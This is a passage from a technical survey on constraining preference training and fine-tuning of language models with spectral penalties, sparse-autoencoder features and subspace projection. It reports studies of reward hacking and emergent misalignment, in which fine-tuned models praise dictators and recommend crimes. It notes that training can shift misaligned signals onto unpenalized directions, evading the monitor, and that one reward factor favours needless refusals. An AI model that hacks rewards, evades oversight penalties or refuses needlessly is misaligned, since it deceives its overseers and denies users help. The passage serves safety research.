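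These experiments provide little evidence about hacking a flawed reward because a program checked the final answers. *GeoAlign* applies a related idea to mathematics and to dialogue, where the reward comes from a learned model. It replaces responses whose hidden states point away from the batch consensus with more typical responses to the same prompt. This improved final performance and made training less erratic. The filter can remove isolated oddities, but if most responses in the batch exploit the same flaw in the reward, it will treat the legitimate ones as outliers.

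### Direct spectral penalties

No published experiment appears to have added a differentiable penalty on effective rank or singular values to RLHF or DPO and then measured gold reward. The reward in SR-GRPO is the nearest equivalent. DecPO's decorrelation penalty should also spread variation over more dimensions, but its experiments did not test for reward hacking either.

One practical obstacle is that estimating the spectrum takes many samples. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 texts. With one vector per answer, a training batch of 64 answers cannot have a rank above 64, even if the model's states vary along thousands of dimensions. Using every token provides more vectors, but it mixes variation within answers with variation between them.

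The other difficulty is choosing a target. SFT and DPO raised the rank of Tülu 3.1 while reinforcement learning lowered it, and each stage improved the model at what it was trained to do. A penalty that always pushes rank in one direction would work against at least one of these stages. A penalty could instead keep rank close to its value in the supervised model, as EPPO does with energy loss. This would avoid having to choose a direction, but it would also resist the compression that seems to accompany successful training on mathematics.

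## Constraining sparse features in preference optimization

Norms and ranks describe hidden states as a whole, so they don't show which concepts have changed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can partly help identify these concepts. This separate network represents a hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as flattery or code syntax. Preference training can penalize changes in these features, compute a reward from a few of them, or restrict its updates to chosen ones.

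### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ of $d$ numbers into a much longer vector $c$, and the decoder turns $c$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$c=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}^\top c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $c$ is one feature's activation, and each feature has a decoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat h$ adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their activations. Training minimizes

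$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|c\|_1,$$

where the second term, the sum of the activations, keeps most of them at zero.

Suppose $h=(3,\,4.2)$, the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $\lambda=0.5$. With only (0.6, 0.8), at strength 5, the SAE reconstructs (3, 4), for a loss of 0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54. Adding (0, 1) at strength 0.2 makes the reconstruction exact but raises the loss to 2.60, so the SAE gets a lower loss by leaving out the remainder (0, 0.2).

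Most of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, typically fewer than 50 of an SAE's 16,000 features are significantly active at once.

### FPO penalizes drift in features

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, propose feature-level constrained preference optimization, or FPO. They wanted a cheaper version of token-level DPO (TDPO), which adds to DPO a KL divergence computed over the whole vocabulary at every token. For Gemma and a text of 1,024 tokens, that requires about 262 million probabilities. FPO compares SAE features instead:

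1. Before training, run the reference model once over all the preference pairs. For each pair, store the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities per token, multiplied by $\beta$. This is the margin $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$. For each answer, pool the SAE activations over its tokens and store the $k$ largest.
2. During training, run the policy on both answers, pass its layer-25 hidden states through the same frozen SAE, and pool the activations in the same way. Layer 25 is the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter model.
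3. Compute the drift $D(y)$ of each answer $y$, which is the sum of squared differences between the two models' pooled activations, divided by $k$. The sum covers only features among the $k$ strongest in either model.
4. Update the policy on the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)-\gamma_{\text{ref}}-\delta\Big),\qquad \delta=\alpha\beta\big(D(y_r)-\text{sg}[D(y_c)]\big).$$

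Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint, and sg means no gradient flows through the term.

Because of the stop-gradient (sg), FPO directly penalizes drift only on the rejected answer. Drift on the chosen answer only reduces the weight of that pair in training. The penalty is also inside the sigmoid, so it fades as the model learns to separate the two answers. FPO therefore constrains drift much more loosely than LDIFS, which applies its penalty to every training input with constant strength.

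Yin and colleagues prove that a small difference in SAE activations implies a small output KL divergence, provided that the SAE reconstructs the final hidden state accurately and the logits change little. The proof compares all the features at each token, while FPO pools them over tokens before comparing. If a feature rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another, the pooled difference is zero, although both predictions may have changed.

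### FPO saves memory more than it improves answers

The table gives FPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against each alternative. TDPO-2 is the version of token-level DPO whose constraint FPO imitates.

| Opponent | 2B, length-controlled | 2B, raw | 9B, length-controlled | 9B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 54.7 | 55.1 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-1 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
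| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 51.8 |

On a benchmark of this size, a win rate must differ from 50% by about 3.5 points to be significant. The headline gain of 5 points is over the SFT model, which had no preference training. The raw leads over the two TDPO versions at 2B also pass the threshold, but mostly disappear after correcting for length. In a later comparison in the same paper, the raw win rate against TDPO-2 appears to be 51.8% instead of 54.0%, which gives some idea of the noise.

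FPO matched TDPO-2 on the other measures of quality. It ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in 64.1% of pairs, against 64.2% for TDPO-2, 63.4% for SimPO and 59.9% for DPO. Output entropy, the measure of diversity, was 1.68 for both FPO and TDPO-2, 1.66 for DPO and 1.64 for SimPO. SimPO with an added output KL penalty had a length-controlled win rate of 50.6%, against 50.2% for FPO in the same comparison, so there is no sign that constraining features produces better answers than constraining outputs.

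The practical benefit of FPO is that it saves memory. It used about 17% less than TDPO-2 and nearly as little as SimPO, because the reference model doesn't have to stay loaded. Yin and colleagues do not report training times, and the initial pass over the data adds computation that SimPO avoids.

The effect of layer choice also suggests that FPO works by approximating output KL with less computation. With the SAE at layer 7, 13 or 19 instead of 25, accuracy on preference pairs fell to between 57% and 60%. Constraining layers 0, 12 and 25 together reduced it to 51.4%, barely better than guessing. The experiments did not measure a gold reward or a known exploit, so they do not show whether FPO reduces reward hacking.

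### SparseRM scores answers along selected directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to choose the inputs of a reward model. They find the 128 features that fire more often on chosen answers and the 128 that fire more often on rejected ones. They then project the last token's hidden state onto the decoder directions of these 256 features and train a small network to turn the projections into a score. The language model stays frozen. About 1,000 preference pairs were enough for training.

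The accuracies below, in percent, are for Gemma-2-9B-it on two safety datasets and a truthfulness dataset:

| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections on selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

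Choosing directions with the SAE was 1.4 to 2.9 points better than choosing them at random, but no better than using the whole hidden state. Using the sparse activations themselves did worst or nearly worst.

Liu and colleagues argue that the advantage appears under distribution shift. They had a policy generate its own preference pairs, discarded those that the reward model flagged as mislabelled, trained the policy with DPO on the rest, and repeated this five times. The final scores on the three tests were 79.9%, 60.4% and 65.2% with SparseRM as the filter, and 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% with a filter that used the whole hidden state. These gaps are within the noise for test sets of about 1,000 examples, and Liu and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run.

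Generated answers also resembled the training data more closely in the 256 projections than in the full hidden state. However, projections can look similar because they share a large average component. Repeating the measurement on random directions would show whether the SAE contributed to this resemblance. Filtering also puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does, so these results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

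### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn sparse factors together with the reward, without an SAE. Their model, BNRM, computes

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\Phi,\qquad \theta\ge0,\ \Phi\ge0,$$

where $\theta$ holds 1,024 factor activations for the answer and $\Phi$ holds one weight per factor, shared by all answers. Both are random quantities whose distributions the model learns. Training adds to the usual reward-model loss a KL penalty that pulls these distributions towards a fixed prior, much as InfoRM does with its code. The prior favours values near zero, which is meant to switch off factors that only reflect accidental correlations.

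With Gemma-2B and 40,000 training pairs, BNRM was 74.2% accurate on familiar pairs, 83.6% on HHH-Alignment and 75.2% on MT-Bench, beating the standard reward model by 5.4, 13.3 and 6.1 points. InfoRM scored 71.6%, 83.9% and 71.4%. When Duan and colleagues swapped the labels of 25% of the pairs, BNRM's lead over the standard model on HHH-Alignment grew to 16.8 points, though GRM came within 2.3 points of BNRM.

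It is unclear how much of this comes from the sparse prior. BNRM's listed learning rate is five times that of the baselines, which could help on its own. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.00001, and reducing it tenfold barely changed RewardBench accuracy (72.7%, against 72.5%). The non-negative architecture may therefore matter more than the penalty.

BNRM also reduced length bias without using length labels. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy rose only from about 34% to 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. ODIN's results show the same mismatch between the drop in length correlation and the gain in accuracy.

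The most direct test of over-optimization used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three reward models compared with Gemma-2-2B, the standard one selected answers with the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. BNRM's selections had the highest gold scores. This is good evidence that BNRM resists over-optimization, at least as measured by one gold model.

The evidence from PPO is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average benchmark gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting models, but their averages for the starting models do not match the individual scores. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two question-answering tests. On one of them, TriviaQA, the score rose from 33% to 72%, an increase so large that it may reflect a change in answer format more than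 in knowledge.

In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the BNRM-trained policy in 51% of judgments and its starting model in 31%. This comparison does not isolate BNRM's contribution, since PPO with an ordinary reward model might also have improved the policy.

Sparse factors make some errors easier to find. In BNRM, factor 343 responded most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, and GPT-5 summarized the factor as mishandled safety and poor answers. Activations and weights cannot be negative, so this factor can only increase the reward. With its weight of 0.03, it slightly increases the reward for needless refusals. A developer could spot and delete such a factor, which is hardly possible with an ordinary reward head.

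### Which features preference training promotes

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a model to steer its own SAE features so they could see which ones preference data reward. Their method, FSRL, freezes the model and adds a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter strengthens or weakens a few features, and the SAE decoder converts these changes into a vector that is added to the hidden state. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss, plus a penalty that keeps the changes sparse.

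A language model then classified the features using their automatically written descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ethics, safety or honesty, while "style" features concerned punctuation, lists and other formatting. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the adapter raised the share of style features among active features by 155% and lowered the share of alignment features by 44%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%.

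Part of the fall in the share of alignment features follows from the rise in style features, because shares must add up to 100%. In the smaller model, style features went from 19% of active features to about 50%. If the shares of all other features had shrunk in proportion, the alignment share would have fallen by 37%, so the rise in style features is the clearer finding.

To test which features mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time:

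| SimPO loss (lower is better) | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Style accounted for more than half of the smaller model's improvement and about a fifth of the larger model's. Over half of the larger model's improvement remained without either category.

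Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change style features. The smaller model's loss fell only to 3.90, but the larger one's fell to 2.62, which preserves 96% of the original improvement. Changing style features had helped lower the larger model's loss but was not necessary. This resembles the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, although the replacement features could also be legitimate. Truthfulness scores rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger.

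The adapter is an imperfect guide to ordinary preference training because it badly damaged the models. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Blocking style features raised these scores only to 19% and 5.6%. After full SimPO training, the same model scored 78% on mathematics, so full training cannot have made the same changes as the adapter. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. An adapter trained with such a penalty would better test what preference training normally promotes.

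### Restricting low-rank updates to a safety subspace

SAE directions can also determine where training starts. LoRA adds a low-rank product $BA$ to a weight matrix, and the columns of $B$ determine which directions this update can change. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds SAE features that differ between safe and unsafe answers and initializes $B$ with their decoder directions. An optional loss, $\|P_{\text{orth}}h\|^2$, penalizes the part of the hidden state outside the resulting safety subspace.

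They tested both components on Gemma-2-2B, with another language model judging whether answers to red-team prompts were safe:

| Method | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 87.6% |
| Subspace loss only | 90.4% |
| SAE initialization only | 96.8% |
| Both | 95.2% |

Adding the loss to the initialization lowered the score by 1.6 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 answers, in which case a gap of this size could easily be chance. A real drop would not be surprising, however, because the loss penalizes everything outside a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, including the grammar and facts that the model needs to write any answer. It penalizes old content as much as new because it does not compare the hidden state with a reference.

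The initialization's benefit is much larger, but the ablation does not show that this benefit depends on the SAE. Wang and colleagues prove that a direct method without an SAE must miss most of the safety subspace, but the direct method in their proof uses only the difference between the average safe and average unsafe hidden states. That difference is a single direction, so it cannot span several dimensions. A basis built from many dense activations, or from random directions, would be a fairer comparison.

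### What an autoencoder can miss

A penalty on SAE features does not account for the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the earlier example, changing the remainder from (0, 0.2) to (0, 0.1) might leave every feature unchanged. When the penalty's gradient passes through the activations, as in FPO, training could shift changes into that remainder. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

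Methods that edit the hidden state avoid part of the problem. FSRL adds its correction to the original state instead of replacing the state with a reconstruction, so it keeps whatever the SAE misses. SparseRM similarly projects the original state onto the chosen directions. Better SAEs may also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of 1. Apart from the bias and interference from other features, the encoder then reads a feature's strength on the same scale as the decoder writes it. This is meant to make features better and more stable, but a sparse code will still lose some information.

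Another difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the hidden states while the SAE stays fixed. A feature's activation may then change simply because the model encodes the same information differently, a problem that squared-distance penalties share. Ferrao and colleagues note that SAEs do not always transfer to instruction-tuned models, especially reasoning models that develop new features. However, Liu and colleagues got good accuracy on instruction-tuned models with SAEs trained on the base versions. FPO's small learning rate should also limit the mismatch, but a longer or more aggressive run would not have this protection.

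One solution is to leave the language model unchanged, as FSRL does during training and *DSPA* (2026) does by steering features only at inference. The SAE then still receives the kind of hidden states it was built for, but this approach cannot reveal features that ordinary fine-tuning would create. Another solution is to train SAEs on more relevant text. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains them on activations from chat data and uses them to compare base and aligned models. However, retraining the SAE during fine-tuning would change the meaning of the features being penalized.

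Even when an SAE fits well, someone must still interpret its features. Wang and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, matching the examples that activate a feature but also many that do not. FPO avoids this problem by treating all strong features alike. BLOCK-EM, covered in the next section, selects features linked to misalignment, so it depends much more on choosing the right ones.

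## Blocking misaligned directions during narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of targeted penalties because the penalty has to block one change in the model while allowing another. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on subjects the examples never mention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained chat models on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

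*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a run with similar loss and clearly better behaviour. Both results can hold if task performance levels off before the loss does. The comparisons below do not include early stopping as a baseline, although it requires little compute.

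Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning shifts the hidden states on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts overlapped considerably, which helps explain how a penalty computed only on one topic, such as legal advice, can change a model's answers on other topics.

### Comparing defences on four harmful datasets

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kaczér and colleagues presented a comparison of defences that a company offering fine-tuning could apply during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples in each case. The defences were:

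- LDIFS, the squared-distance penalty on hidden states.
- An output KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, computed on the training text.
- Preventative steering, which adds an "evil" persona vector to the hidden states during training and drops it afterwards. The vector is the average difference between the model's states when a system prompt asks for evil answers and when it asks for helpful ones.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
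- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless instruction-following examples equal to 5% of the data. The researchers picked these at random, or selected those whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. The best version of the selection also dropped refusals.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to eight open questions, each in three formats. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on each dataset. The last column gives the average rate of harmful answers to new questions from the training domain. A high rate there is good because it shows that the model can still learn from the training data with the defence in place.

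| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Narrow task (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 35.7 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 36.0 |
| Output KL | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 19.2 |
| Preventative steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 34.6 |
| Random safety data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 35.5 |
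| Selected safety data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 36.3 |

LDIFS had almost no effect. Output KL removed 92% of the broad misalignment on average but nearly halved performance on the narrow task. Selected safety data worked about as well as steering and preserved performance on the narrow task.

Steering's effect on the narrow task depended on the data. The model learned to write insecure code about as well with steering as without a defence (51.3% against 51.6%), but harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. One plausible reason is that giving harmful advice relies on the same direction as general malice, while writing flawed code does not.

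Each figure comes from a single run. The legal results for steering and selected data, 1.00% and 0.79%, seem to correspond to 24 and 19 answers out of 2,400. The paper also reports two results for output KL at the same strength on the legal data, 2.21% and 2.96%. The ranking of the best defences is therefore uncertain, but their lead over LDIFS is far too large to be noise.

The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-32B, where legal training without a defense produced 40.8% misaligned answers. Steering cut this to 0.6%, but it also cut harmful answers on the legal task itself from 31.3% to 0.9%. Misalignment was 4.0% with selected safety data and 3.2% with random safety data, so selection helped only when the researchers increased the added data to 50%. They did not report LDIFS for the larger model.

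### Was the distance penalty too weak?

An appendix gives results for LDIFS at five weights from 0.01 to 1.0. On the legal data, broad misalignment stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%, and harmful answers on the narrow task stayed between 20.4% and 22.2%. The other datasets showed no clear trend either. A penalty strong enough to hold the hidden states in place should also slow learning of the narrow task, as output KL did. Increasing the weight a hundredfold barely changed either rate, which suggests that the penalty never constrained the model.

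LDIFS's weak effect is surprising because the published formula is a sum, not an average, so even a weight of 0.01 should have overwhelmed the ordinary training loss. The software may average where the formula sums, or the penalty's gradient may not have reached the weights. Either way, LDIFS did nothing at these settings, but keeping hidden states close to a reference might still prevent emergent misalignment. Raising the weight until performance on the narrow task begins to drop would test this.

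The KL penalty was sensitive to its weight. A weight of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment to 0.54% after training on insecure code and barely affected the narrow task, but it left 18.4% of answers misaligned after legal training. A developer who does not know what the training data contain would have difficulty choosing a weight that suits both datasets.

### Costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also trained with each defence on data that do not cause misalignment. One task redefined the arithmetic operators, for example by swapping plus and times, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The other defences had little effect on accuracy.

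Redefined arithmetic is an artificial case because it requires answers to which the original model assigns almost no probability. Answering questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, was a more realistic task. The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy there, which was 44.6% compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Preventative steering raised accuracy by more, from 40.7% to 48.9% averaged over five seeds. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting, but the cause is unclear.

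Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics with GRPO, using three seeds:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO | 90.66% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 1 | 66.00% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 5 | 38.33% |
| GRPO with output KL, weight 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO with 5% random safety data | 91.30% |

This is probably because the answers in supervised training come from the dataset, so the vector cannot degrade them. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers while the vector disturbs its hidden states, and a large disturbance leaves few good answers to reinforce. Steering at strength 5 is therefore a promising defence for supervised fine-tuning but a poor default for a service that also offers reinforcement learning.

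### Finding features that cause misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize a small set of SAE features. They first need a model that is already misaligned. They made one by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, and compared it with the original at layer 20. The SAE there has about 131,000 features, far too many to test individually, so the search proceeds in three stages:

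1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to provoke misaligned answers, and average each feature's activation over the tokens. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Test whether each candidate affects behaviour. The test adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to every token's hidden state. Pushing the original model in the direction that fine-tuning took should induce misalignment, and pushing the misaligned model the other way should repair it. Keep about 40 features from each group.
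3. Vary the strength of the push for each remaining feature. Record its effect at the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 best features.

The second stage matters because fine-tuning changes many features unrelated to misalignment. For instance, fine-tuning on bad financial advice presumably also strengthens features for money and confident tone.

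### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then start again from the original model and fine-tune it with an added penalty. Write $K^+$ for the selected features that rose during the misaligned run and $K^-$ for those that fell. With $z_k^{\theta}$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ for the activations of feature $k$ in the trained and original models on the same token, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\theta}-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k^{\theta}\big)^2\Big].$$

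The average covers only the answer's tokens. Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model. If training raises it to 2, the penalty is $1.5^2=2.25$, but if training lowers it to 0.2, the penalty is zero. LDIFS would penalize both changes, along with changes in every other direction.

With no penalty, training on bad financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers to 29 held-out prompts. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with almost no incoherent answers. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalized one gave a better trade-off. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed near its starting level.

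For their main result, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the 20 features found in finance also work when training on six target domains, including health advice, legal advice and vulnerable code. With a penalty weight of 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, averaged over the domains and two seeds. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the target task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Success at the target task again means giving the bad advice, so the penalty removed most of the broad misalignment while preserving most of the narrow kind. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own SAE and its own set of features.

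This is considerably stronger evidence than a gain of a few points on a chat benchmark, because the effect is large, holds across domains and model families, and was measured on prompts that did not overlap with those used to select features. Its weakness is the overlap in judges: Qwen2.5-72B was the judge during feature selection and also supplied half of the final scores, with Llama-3.3-70B supplying the other half.

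The paper also reports that a version with 42 features improved performance on the target task, but it gives the improvement as 40.37% in one place and 24.65% in another, both at a weight of 10,000. The result with 20 features is therefore safer to rely on.

### Baselines and controls

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with output KL, inoculation prompting, preventative steering, and steering applied only after training. They varied the strength of each intervention and plotted the reduction in misalignment against performance on the target task. BLOCK-EM had the best trade-off throughout. They tested the KL baseline at eight nonzero strengths from 0.01 to 1, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why it did worse. They did not include LDIFS as a baseline.

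Several controls changed the features or how the penalty treated them:

- Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.
- Penalizing the 20 features with the largest activation shifts, without the steering tests, reduced it only partly.
- Keeping the selected features but shuffling which ones the penalty stopped from rising and which from falling weakened the effect.
- Penalizing only the rising features, or only the falling ones, also worked less well than penalizing both.

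Misalignment fell as the number of selected features grew from 1 to 20, dropping sharply at around 13. Penalizing only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop seems to depend on penalizing enough of the mechanism's features at once. Repeating the procedure at the final layer worked much less well, though the SAE for that layer came from the base model and did not quite match the chat version. FPO had the opposite pattern, which makes sense if it approximates a penalty on outputs while BLOCK-EM acts on a process that starts earlier in the network.

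### Misalignment returns with longer training

The results above come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One model trained for two passes at a penalty weight of 3,000 gave misaligned answers to about 32% of the held-out prompts. Its penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still under control and the misalignment must have arisen by some other means.

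Misalignment might have returned by one of three routes. Fine-tuning might have changed what the SAE features mean, but this is less likely because the SAE still reconstructed the hidden states well. The layers above the penalty might have learned to compensate for it, but misalignment still returned when those layers were frozen, so changes to them are not necessary. The remaining possibility is that the lower layers learned to use other directions at layer 20.

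An experiment that swapped hidden states between models supports this third explanation. As the misaligned model generated each token, the researchers replaced its layer-20 state for that token with the original model's. Misaligned answers disappeared, no answers became incoherent, and only 2% were refusals, even though the upper layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The harmful signal must therefore have been present by layer 20. A second feature search on the misaligned model found new features with about 60% of the steering effect of the original set. Penalizing both sets (100 features) kept misalignment lower during longer training.

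BLOCK-EM shows in practice that training can keep a penalty low by moving information off the penalized directions. The method helps in short runs, but a low penalty value is no evidence that a longer run is still safe. Monitoring therefore has to measure behaviour, or at least directions that the penalty does not cover.

### Projecting a persona subspace out

In July 2026, Nadaf reported a stricter intervention, which removes part of the hidden state during training instead of penalizing it. The part to remove is identified in the original Qwen2.5-14B chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model generate an answer under a neutral prompt, then ran the model on that same answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in hidden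 states came only from the description of the writer. Nadaf collected these differences across medicine, finance, sports and code. The subspaces for the four domains overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, which may help explain why features found in one domain transfer to others.

With an orthonormal basis $U$ of four directions, the edit at each of three layers is

$$h\leftarrow h-UU^\top h.$$

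Nadaf blocked the misaligned directions at every step while fine-tuning the model on narrow bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with none on any of the 83 test prompts. The 27.7% rate without blocking comes from three seeds and has a 95% confidence interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so incoherent answers don't explain the drop.

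Adding the subspace to the original model's hidden states produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Removing it from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it afterwards. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), although Nadaf trained fewer weight matrices in that comparison.

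The main drawback is that the score on the narrow task also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. The task was to give bad advice, and its score came from the same alignment scale as the main result, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would have lowered the task score. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the method removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character at all. All the measurements also come from one model.

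The main effect is more credible because an earlier method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, also reduced misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, explain that this method also removes directions during training and restores them for testing. It reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. It finds its directions with interpretability methods instead of by contrasting two described writers.

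### What a tested target adds

On the legal data, preventative steering left 1.00% misaligned answers and LDIFS left 26.75%. This comparison does not reliably show that acting on a chosen direction succeeds where restraining the whole hidden state fails, because LDIFS may have been applied too weakly. Output KL does not target a chosen direction either, and it prevented most of the misalignment, so a general restraint can work if it is strong enough.

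Output KL, a general constraint, removed 92% of the misalignment in the Qwen experiments but reduced performance on the narrow task by 46%. BLOCK-EM removed about as much misalignment in Llama with a 4% loss. The models, datasets and judges differ, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the same ordering when they ran both methods. Constraining only a tested target appears to leave more of the model free to learn.

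The random controls are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, so penalizing 20 random ones would hardly disturb the model. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry on average less than 0.1% of a hidden state's squared length, and the persona subspace may carry far more. Nadaf acknowledges that a control matched for this share is missing. The controls using the features with the largest shifts and the shuffled signs are more informative, because both penalize features that move during fine-tuning. Both did worse than the full method, so the steering tests and the correct signs each help.

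A subspace that passes causal tests may still affect more than misalignment. Removing Nadaf's subspace prevented misalignment and adding it produced misalignment, but removing it also abolished the narrow task. How long the protection lasts may depend on the blocking method. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass with the subspace removed, although a second pass is a short test. An earlier penalty on trait directions by Chen and colleagues failed, according to Nadaf, because training represented the traits along other directions.

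### Adding or subtracting the direction

It can seem strange that adding an evil vector during training makes the finished model less evil. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the training data call for an activation of 3 along the evil direction, and the original model has 0. Three kinds of training then leave different results once the intervention ends:

| During training | What the weights learn to supply | Left afterwards |
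|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3 | 3 |
| Add 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Subtract 5 | 8 | 8 |

Projection differs from all three, because it leaves training no incentive to supply anything along the direction.

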